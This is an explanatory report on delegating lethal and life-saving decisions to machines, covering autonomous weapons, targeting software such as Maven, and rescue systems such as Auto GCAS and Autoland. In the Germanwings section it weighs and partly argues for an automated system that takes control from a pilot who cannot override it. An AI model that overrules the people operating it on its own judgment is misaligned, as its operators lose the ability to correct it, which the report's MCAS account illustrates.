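# Entrusting lethal and life-saving decisions to machines, and what makes a human-machine team understandable

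## What does it mean to entrust a machine with a decision over life and death?

Some machines take actions that can save or kill people, under conditions that people set beforehand but without anyone approving the act at the time. A fighter aircraft with automatic ground-collision avoidance saves its pilot by pulling up by itself when the pilot has passed out and the aircraft is heading for the ground. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that circles until it finds something to hit), needs no known target at launch. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) describes how the weapon searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. The strike destroys the radar and may kill anyone working nearby.

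Lawyers, soldiers, philosophers and engineers have argued for more than a decade about entrusting life-and-death decisions to machines, mostly about weapons. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people use "autonomous", "in the loop" and "the machine decides" for quite different arrangements.

### Autonomous weapons, drones and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the United States armed forces, defines them in nearly the same words. Any weapon that functions this way fits the definition, even if it doesn't look like a robot or use artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out. The person who activates the weapon may therefore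 not know which object it will strike, or when and where.

At the United Nations, a Group of Governmental Experts has worked on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report with its own characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers any combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator and with loss of life as the result. The group's chair noted that coverage depends on a system's capability rather than its intended purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. The word "capable" therefore widens the text a good deal,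 to include weapons meant mainly for some other job that can also do these things. The report is not binding, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quoted the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complaining that states had diluted it in the last hours of the talks.

The pilot of a remotely piloted drone sits elsewhere but still flies the aircraft and decides whether to fire. Remote control is therefore different from autonomy, which depends on whether a person or the machine picks the target. A single drone may have both a distant pilot and a weapon that finds its own targets.

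A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action while a person formally decides. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Israel has reportedly used such software to inform its targeting in Gaza. SIPRI adds that the expert group's draft characterization would not cover it. The exclusion follows from the definition, since a person decides whether to act on each proposal. The software meets that definition whether the person approves a proposal after a few seconds' glance or spends an hour on it.

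The definition is also difficult to apply to networks. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter who wrote both the EJIL: Talk! post and the Lieber Institute's account of the Harpy, considers a network in which one sensor detects a possible target, another component validates it and a third attacks it, with the roles changing according to circumstances. He argues that, under the September wording, it may not be possible to say in advance which components make up the weapon. A commander might then be entrusting the decision to a changing set of components.

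### The loop, and the time it leaves a person

Military writers describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop". A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until the person approves each action, on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop when no person can intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these positions to the weapon categories in the American directive. A human is in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, on the loop for "operator-supervised" weapons, and out of the loop for weapons that need no further intervention.

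| Arrangement | Who picks the particular target | When a person can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | Up to the moment of firing |
| Decision-support system | A person, from the software's proposals | Before approving each proposal |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target (in the loop) | The operator | Before launch |
| Supervised autonomous weapon (on the loop) | The weapon | Before activation, and again between the weapon's selection of a target and the damage |
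| Autonomous weapon that acts too fast or too far away to stop (out of the loop) | The weapon | Before activation only |

When a person is in the loop, the weapon waits for their decision, and they have as much time as the battle allows. A person on the loop has only the time between the machine's action and its effect. The American directive requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a stop button that always takes effect too late would not qualify. When people are out of the loop, they have to do all their deliberating beforehand.

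The border between "on" and "out of" the loop is hard to hold in practice. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a given area. The commander can switch the gun off, but the entry does not count this as being on the loop, because the gun both selects and attacks by itself. It treats the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome the same way, because people may oversee these defences, but their ability to monitor and react falls far behind the machine's. The directive instead sorts weapons by design, so a weapon is supervised, though still autonomous, if its designers gave operators the means to intervene. If the test is whether operators have time to intervene, the same sentry gun's classification can change from one day to the next, because a guard may be able to stop it when one person wanders into range but not when twenty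 do.

### What "the machine decides" can mean

The phrase covers at least three arrangements, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

Sometimes the machine carries out a human choice. An operator picks out a particular tank and fires a homing missile, and the guidance system steers it there. The directive also covers the choice of a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not of a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. The chair of the UN expert group drew the same distinction. Some weapons are borderline cases. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an American missile designed to release six anti-armour submunitions over a group of vehicles, where each one would search for a vehicle and attack it. A person would choose the group and each submunition would select a vehicle within it, so the American definition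 seems to make this a semi-autonomous weapon, even though no person would decide which crew was hit.

In other cases, the machine applies a human rule to a situation nobody foresaw. People decided that the Harpy should treat radars with certain signatures as targets, without considering the particular radar it attacks. Every rule covers some situations its writers did not imagine, but a soldier applying one can notice that something is odd, whereas the Harpy can check only what its designers gave it the sensors and signatures to check. The aircraft that pulls up also applies a rule this way, since engineers set the conditions without knowing that this pilot would black out above this hillside. Delegation, in the sense that matters for the moral and legal debate, means leaving the decision in the particular case to a machine under conditions that people set beforehand.

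A machine could also choose the rule, for example by adding a new kind of object to its own target list or lowering the level of confidence at which it attacks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group, called on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in the field. Shortly before the group adopted its final report, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the text leaves room for autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorized, which would mean applying a rule rather than choosing one.

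Machine learning blurs the line. Sari's other example is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with a mode that learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and then matches them against what its camera detects. People choose the type of target, but the learning process determines which visible features represent that type, and those may not be the features that make an object a lawful target. Part of the rule for identifying targets therefore comes from the machine, even if the target list never changes. The machine needs no purposes or conscience for this to happen. *Warfare* treats a machine that has them as hypothetical and describes today's weapons as tools that operators use.

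### Where people still decide

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places its duties on people and states. Three of its rules govern the choice of targets. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

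By the time a Harpy strikes, people have already made most of the decisions that these rules call for. Commanders have issued rules of engagement, which set out when and against what their forces may use force. Designers and operators have classed active hostile radars as military objectives, assembled the signature library and set how closely a signal must match it. Someone has chosen the area and the moment of launch. The weapon still has to find a signal, assess the match and select this emitter as the target. Sari calls the last step "individuation", and he thinks the legal problem lies there. Establishing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not, in his example, an ice-cream van.

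Sari and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagree about when the legally decisive judgment takes place. As Sari reports it, the ICRC holds that people cannot hand legal judgments to a machine. They must make them at activation, when they must satisfy themselves that every strike the weapon could carry out, over its whole area and period of operation, will be lawful. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the specific object under attack, and at activation there is no specific object yet. If only humans may judge, and only before activation, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

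His objection is hard to answer for a weapon that roams widely among mixed civilian and military traffic, but it is weaker when the limits are tight. Someone who sends a Harpy over a stretch of open sea for twenty minutes, knowing that only enemy warships there emit the signals in its library, has come close to judging each possible strike in advance. This is why the ICRC wants strict limits on target types, duration and area. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asks states to confine these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to prohibit those that target people. A warship is much less likely than a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time to be in civilian use when the weapon strikes.

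Proportionality is even harder to settle in advance, because it depends on who and what happens to be near the target. Sari sees three options. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which loses the speed that was the reason for using it. It can make the assessment itself, which he says most observers think current systems cannot do. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be harmed, which makes it less useful.

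Many people who want limits on autonomous weapons call for meaningful human control, by which they mean that people should keep enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be theirs. Exactly what this requires is disputed. The ICRC considers it essential that the weapon identify, select and attack targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way, since people can hardly control what they cannot foresee. American policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. Türkiye likewise told the expert group that references to control should not mean constant direct control in every phase. An officer who studied the area carefully before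 launching a Harpy has exercised judgment in the American sense, but whether the officer also controlled the strike depends on how much of it he or she could foresee.

### Rescue, killing and the team that has to understand itself

Most of the literature treats machines that rescue and machines that kill separately. In an *AI Magazine* editorial, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*, Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019) brought several strands of this work together. They discussed teams in which people and machines have different roles and depend on one another to reach a shared goal. They argued that a machine trained for such a team needs a picture of its human teammate's task as well as its own. If people then let the machine take over when its human teammate fails, "lives may be saved". Their examples are a train whose driver lets it reach an unsafe speed, an airliner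 whose copilot tries to crash it, and a fighter whose pilot has blacked out. They also wanted the machine's actions to be explainable to its teammates and to society, and believed this would take a mathematical theory of interdependence, the state in which what one member should do depends on what another does.

The editorial introduces a special issue and reports no experiment. It overstates its case in saying that lives may be saved "if, and only if" people let the machine take over, because a second human could sometimes step in instead. More important here, it recommends takeovers only for rescues. The greatest concern it raises about weapons is an AI system interpreting a nuclear confrontation with no human in the loop. It cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose screen flashed "Missile launch" five times in September 1983 after a satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for American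 missiles. Petrov reported a false alarm, but a machine free to act on the warning would have been dangerous because of its speed.

Yet the authors also observe that military situations increasingly require information to be processed faster than humans can manage. Defenders of autonomous weapons start from the same observation, so the editorial leaves open whether people may delegate the decision to kill for the same reasons they delegate the decision to rescue. The unconscious pilot cannot decide anything, while the officer with the Harpy could wait for a target and chooses not to. The pilot also benefits from the takeover and can agree to it before the flight, but nobody asks the crew at the radar for consent. The moral disagreement is over whether such differences forbid the weapon or only call for stricter conditions.

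The other question is whether the people in a human-machine team can tell what the team is doing, why, and what it will do next, early enough to act on it. A team can lack this property, called understandability, even when the machine's sensors work well. The editorial's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car detected her 6 seconds before impact and selected emergency braking 1.3 seconds before, but the emergency brakes were not operational. The human operator took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before impact and began to brake a second after it. Lawless and colleagues judge that the car "performed appropriately", which is generous because it did not brake. They more usefully point out that the car had almost five seconds in which it could have alerted the operator to what it had detected, but nobody had programmed it to do so.

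## Which lethal decisions do armed forces already leave to machines?

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, from June 2026, calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". In November Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, pointed to growing reports that armies are testing and deploying them. Both statements are probably right, but neither gives an example, and the known cases differ greatly in what people leave to the machine. The evidence is best for guns that defend ships against missiles, because navies advertise how automated these guns are. The evidence on weapons that search for vehicles or people comes mostly from manufacturers, armies at war and unnamed officials.

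| Practice | What the machine settles | What a person sees before the strike | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and base defence | Which incoming object to fire at, and when | A radar picture, sometimes for seconds | USS Gravely, Red Sea, January 2024 |
| Munitions that search for a target type | Which object in the area matches the type | The area and the type, but not the object | Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 (disputed) |
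| Drones that finish an attack alone | How to reach the target once the radio link fails | The target or group of targets, until the link fails | Operation Spiderweb, Russia, June 2025 |
| Targeting software | Which sites or people to propose, and in what order | A proposal, for as long as the reviewer has | Maven, Iran, 2026 |

### Ships and bases under missile attack

A missile that skims the waves can hit a ship less than a minute after radar first detects it, so navies let a machine fire by itself. In automatic mode, the US Navy's Phalanx gun detects an incoming object, assesses from its speed and course whether it is a threat, and shoots. The crew's main decision is when to switch this mode on. A land version protects bases against rockets and mortar shells.

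On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile flew towards the American destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, announced that the ship had shot it down. Unnamed officials told CNN that the missile had come within about a mile and that the ship's Phalanx gun had destroyed it. It is unclear from their account whether the gun fired in automatic mode or on a sailor's command.

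Most of these guns' targets have nobody on board, which helps explain why this use draws little protest. The decision to fire becomes lethal when the target is a crewed aircraft, and air defences have fired on such aircraft by mistake.

### Munitions that search for a target type

The Harpy has been able to find and attack radars by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is much harder to establish whether any weapon has searched for soldiers or vehicles in the same way.

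The most famous claim concerns Libya. In 2020 the forces of the UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove back the troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. In a March 2021 report, the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote that remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. Newspapers presented this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

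The panel's text does not support that headline. It mentions piloted drones and the Kargu-2 together, so a reader cannot tell which of them hit whom, and it identifies nobody killed by a Kargu-2 that had chosen the target itself. A munition without a data link may be searching for a target or flying to one that an operator picked earlier. The maker, STM, states that a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes and, as Just Security reports, disputes that the weapon acted autonomously. But STM can speak only for the use it intended, and soldiers may have used the drone differently. The best-supported claim is that the Kargu-2 was present in Libya.

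More recently, Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U, a loitering munition in use since February 2025, as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off all radio control. Ukraine is a party to the war, but it can examine the wreckage of Russian drones, which gives its claim about the hardware some weight. The wreckage is weaker evidence of whether the crew let the software choose the target on a given flight.

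Just Security interprets the Pentagon's directive to mean that American forces do not currently have authority to deploy fully autonomous offensive weapons. No report contradicts this, but the Pentagon has not directly confirmed it. Some projects under development could produce such weapons, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

### Ukraine's drones after the radio link fails

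Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between pilots and drones, so manufacturers have built drones that can keep tracking a target after the link is lost. The pilot still chooses the target, but the machine takes over the steering. It also takes over the decision to continue the attack, since nobody can call it off if a civilian walks into view. A drone with only this capability is no more autonomous than a homing missile fired at a chosen tank.

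Operation Spiderweb went somewhat further. In June 2025 Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets by hand, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets through its camera, and detonate by itself on impact. It is well established that the drones struck the airfields, but how often the software, rather than a pilot, chose which aircraft to hit is known mainly from the Ukrainian side. Footage of a drone reaching a parked bomber does little to show which of them chose it.

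Parked bombers are an easy case, because they stay where the operator saw them. In a hypothetical scenario from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, they are making choices that the operator never made, although the hardware and the order have not changed.

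The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times in 2026 all said that they always leave the final strike decision to people. One of them, Aero Center, builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. Its director, Ihor Matviyuk, said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because of camouflage, though better software may solve that problem. These interviews are evidence of how the firms build their drones in 2026, but they don't cover every workshop or unit.

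### Software that lists targets in Gaza and Iran

The dispute over decision-support systems is about how much of a check human approval provides. Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures to attack in Gaza. The army acknowledged in November 2023 that the system helps produce targets quickly, and said that an analyst checks its recommendations against their own identification.

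Lavender deals with people, and accounts of it differ. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources put the system's error rate at about 10 percent. The army replied that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

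Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists and was used in work on targets. They disagree about whether officers treated its output as a decision or as one piece of information among others, and about whether they really checked it. The six officers' accounts are hard to dismiss because they describe similar practices. But outsiders have seen neither the system nor the approval records, so the numbers depend on the officers' word.

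Such software came into wider use in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the Pentagon. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It can list targets by type, rank them by importance and suggest which unit should strike with which weapon. Since late 2024 it has incorporated Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic. After a strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders could go from identifying a target to acting on it "all from one system".

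The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites press reports that Maven with Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure has not been officially confirmed, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (March 2026) gives a reason for caution. It reports that the American military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites it had identified long before.

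A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. Nothing known about Maven contradicts this, but the Pentagon has not said how long reviewers spent on a proposal or how many they turned down, which would show how meaningful their approval was. There is also little public evidence on the quality of the proposals. In Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Those figures predate the merger with Claude and cover only object recognition, which is one part of choosing a target.

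### The school in Minab

No published evidence establishes that AI selected the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab as a target. At least one American missile hit the school on the first morning of the war. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

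The error officials describe predates the software. The school had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

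In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed humans. In May, Klare wrote that AI's role was unclear, but also that the school had been on an AI-generated target list, which the other accounts do not support. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the error, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises the officials' explanation that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

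These accounts can be reconciled. The false label could have come from people and an old database, and some reviewers could have let it pass because they assumed the software would have caught it. In that case, they relied on the software for a check that, according to its maker, it was not responsible for. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes how the site passed reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, all of whom started from the same wrong classification. More than 1,000 potential targets needed approval within days, and Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

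The Minab school strike also has possible explanations that don't involve AI. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If so, some of those in charge went ahead knowing the data were doubtful, and misplaced trust in software explains less. A UN fact-finding mission also blamed a failure to verify. It concluded that the United States acted recklessly, on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. That intelligence fits poorly with the account that the building was hit merely because it still had an old label.

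The Pentagon's report could settle some of this. In mid-October it was still unpublished, and officials intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until it appears, the finding about AI rests on unnamed officials describing a document the public cannot read. The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (April 2026) that AI's role matters less than people think, because the fault lies with a flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI. That seems right about blame, but anyone who wants to repair the process needs to know whether reviewers skipped a check because they trusted Maven to do it.

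### Why outsiders can rarely tell

The Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on whether to attack. If armies use them this way, the drones' settings and rules of use make them semi-autonomous weapons, even though they can carry out a whole mission alone. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon acts autonomously depends on "the choice to let it do so" as well as on its technical capacity.

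A video or a captured drone may show what a weapon can do, but it seldom shows which mode the crew had chosen. An investigator would need the orders, the software settings for that mission and the logs to establish that, and the army that fired the weapon usually holds all three and keeps them secret. Statements by those involved are less reliable evidence, because contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, as Just Security points out, and a maker has a strong incentive to stress human control after a disputed attack.

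Targeting software raises a different difficulty. There may be a genuine record of an officer approving each strike, but an outsider would still have to find out whether the officer had the time and information to refuse. Even Congress has struggled to learn what happened in Minab. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator who sits on both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information.

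## When do people let a machine take over to save a life?

Machines that take control to save someone are well documented, unlike weapons that choose their own targets, about which little is public. Air forces and manufacturers like to publicise rescues, and the pilot usually survives to describe what happened. The best documented of these machines is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has been fitting to its F-16 fighters since 2014.

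### The fighter that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, lost their sense of which way is up, or concentrated on a target for too long. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

The Air Force could have acted on this much earlier. Engineers at its research laboratory had a working system in the early 1990s, Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery*, but the programme stopped because of what the accident data seemed to show. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the data and noticed that the study he had received left out flying hours, which are needed to calculate accident rates. Once he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly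 or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

Throughout a flight, the system repeatedly combines the aircraft's GPS position with its altitude and looks up the ground ahead in an onboard digital terrain map. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an escape manoeuvre began now. While that path clears the terrain, the system does nothing. As the margin runs out, it prompts the pilot to pull up. If the pilot doesn't, the autopilot takes over when the predicted path touches the terrain, according to Edwards AFB, the California base that helped to test the system. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at about 5 g, so the pilot feels five times their normal weight. When the aircraft is safe, the pilot gets control back.

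The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. If it always acted at the same height, it would act too late in fast dives or keep interrupting pilots needlessly in slow ones. By a rough calculation, an aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses about 450 metres of height in a 5-g pull-up, plus almost 180 metres for every second spent rolling upright first. At half that speed, it loses only about 110 metres in the pull-up.

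In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was shouting "Two recover" over the radio and thought the student had less than four seconds to live. The aircraft rolled upright and climbed. O'Sullivan learned only from the cockpit recording after the mission whether the student had woken up or the machine had flown the recovery.

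Shapiro lists three requirements that the system must satisfy, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without the system stepping in.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system was built to prevent collisions, but that goal comes last because its designers would rather miss a rescue than throw a healthy pilot into a violent manoeuvre. A false alarm creates a new danger, whereas a missed rescue leaves the pilot no worse off than without the system. Pilots would also probably switch the system off after a few false alarms.

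Edwards AFB reports that pilots in O'Sullivan's squadron receive a briefing on what the system does and check that it is on before they fly. A pilot can cancel the automatic recovery at any time, and a pilot who is disoriented but awake can also start a recovery by hand.

The latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, claimed at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved when it announced a contract to equip Israeli fighters, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. Even the official count of 12 pilots exceeds the 10 lives that the Air Force expected in 2016 to save over the remaining service life of its F-16s.

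The evidence for each rescue is fairly convincing, since a recording shows the aircraft diving, the pilot doing nothing and the autopilot pulling up. The first rescue came in late 2014, when Auto GCAS pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes, but this is a forecast, and a list of rescues cannot confirm it because the list leaves out the crashes that still happened.

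The flight tests are also strong evidence, within limits. By autumn 2010 the laboratory had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were a fair sample, the true failure rate is very likely below about 1 in 550, which is more than good enough for a pilot who would otherwise almost certainly die. But this rate covers only recoveries that had already begun, and the tests provide little evidence of how often the system would start one unnecessarily.

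### Emergency landings, and a pilot who wants to crash

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds, whereas Garmin's Autoland keeps control until the aircraft has stopped on a runway. The American aviation regulator first certified Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically when the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport based on runway length, weather, fuel and terrain, announces the emergency over the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

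Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air carrying only its two pilots landed itself near Denver after taking off from Aspen. The automated radio message announced that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news reports repeated this. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said instead that the cabin had suddenly lost pressure, the pilots had put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland had engaged automatically, as designed. The pilots were able to fly, but they left the system on and monitored it because they were in icy cloud over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed.

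If the operator is right, this was a different kind of delegation from the unconscious student's, because two capable people judged the machine to be the safer pilot. The system also gave air traffic controllers a wrong explanation of what was happening in the cockpit. The error did no harm here, but a controller who believes nobody is awake may not try very hard to talk to the crew.

In both cases the machine assists the pilot. Lawless and colleagues go further and suggest that an AI system could take control from a pilot who threatens the lives of others by putting the aircraft into a safe mode. Their example is Germanwings Flight 9525, whose copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit on 24 March 2015 and flew the airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. They also cite a milder version from Gill Pratt of Toyota, a "guardian angel" that would leave drivers in control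 almost all the time and step in when they were drunk or distracted.

Such an airliner would need to detect that a mountain was ahead and that nobody was turning away, which is roughly what Auto GCAS already does. It would not need to recognise that a pilot was suicidal. The hard part is the override. An F-16 pilot can cancel a recovery, and a suicidal airline pilot with the same control could do so too, so the proposal works only if the airliner's pilot cannot override the system.

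There are good reasons not to let a machine overrule a pilot. In January 2009 a captain whose engines had both failed landed an airliner on the Hudson River in New York, and all 155 people survived. A machine that could overrule him would have needed to recognise that he had a good reason to descend towards water. The Germanwings crash also shows that a safeguard can have dangerous side effects. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and let whoever was inside block the entry code, so that hijackers could not get in. The same feature kept the Germanwings captain out. After the crash the European regulator recommended a much simpler remedy than a machine override, keeping two people in the cockpit at all times.

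Still, the case for a machine that refuses is stronger than this suggests. The passengers, whose lives were at stake, would surely have agreed to it. A designer could limit the refusal to the final seconds before a collision with high ground, when there is hardly ever a legitimate reason to continue. The remaining worry is that the machine might be wrong about the aircraft's situation and the pilot unable to correct it.

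### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how serious that worry is. Boeing added a function called MCAS to make the new model handle like older 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, which can lead to a stall, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the aircraft towards the ground, and would do so again after the pilots corrected it.

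In October 2018, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. They did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The day before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the tail.

The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, is harder to explain by secrecy alone. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and reminded them of the procedure for switching off the motor. The crew did switch it off, but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they had reached. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from both crashes to 346.

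The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had counted on pilots to recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS action quickly. Boeing's simulator tests had not included the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The pilots were supposed to be the backup, but they faced a confusing cockpit, and MCAS kept undoing their corrections.

MCAS would have failed the first two requirements that Auto GCAS had to meet, because it put aircraft in danger and interfered when there was no need. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once per event and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter.

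A common argument for keeping people involved is that humans and machines make different errors, so each can catch some of the other's. McCoy, Burkell and colleagues make this argument in *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (2019). They use airliners as their example, though they admit that pilots cause many accidents and can lose skills they seldom practise. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the human knows what the machine is doing and has enough power to stop it. In the crashes, the Lion Air crew didn't know what the machine was doing, and the Ethiopian crew didn't have enough power to stop it.

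### Triage, where one rescue can cost another

In the cases so far, everyone but the suicidal pilot wants the same thing. There is no such agreement in medical triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can treat at once. A medic who spends ten minutes on one soldier may lose another, and experienced medics disagree about some of these choices.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started its In the Moment programme in 2022 to study whether people would delegate life-saving decisions to a machine. Engineers usually test software against correct answers, but these decisions may have none. The programme measures what guides the choices of trusted medical professionals, such as their willingness to take risks, and then adjusts an algorithm until it weighs those things as a particular person does. To evaluate this method, DARPA planned to show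 triage professionals the decisions of humans, adjusted algorithms and unadjusted ones, without revealing which was which, and ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

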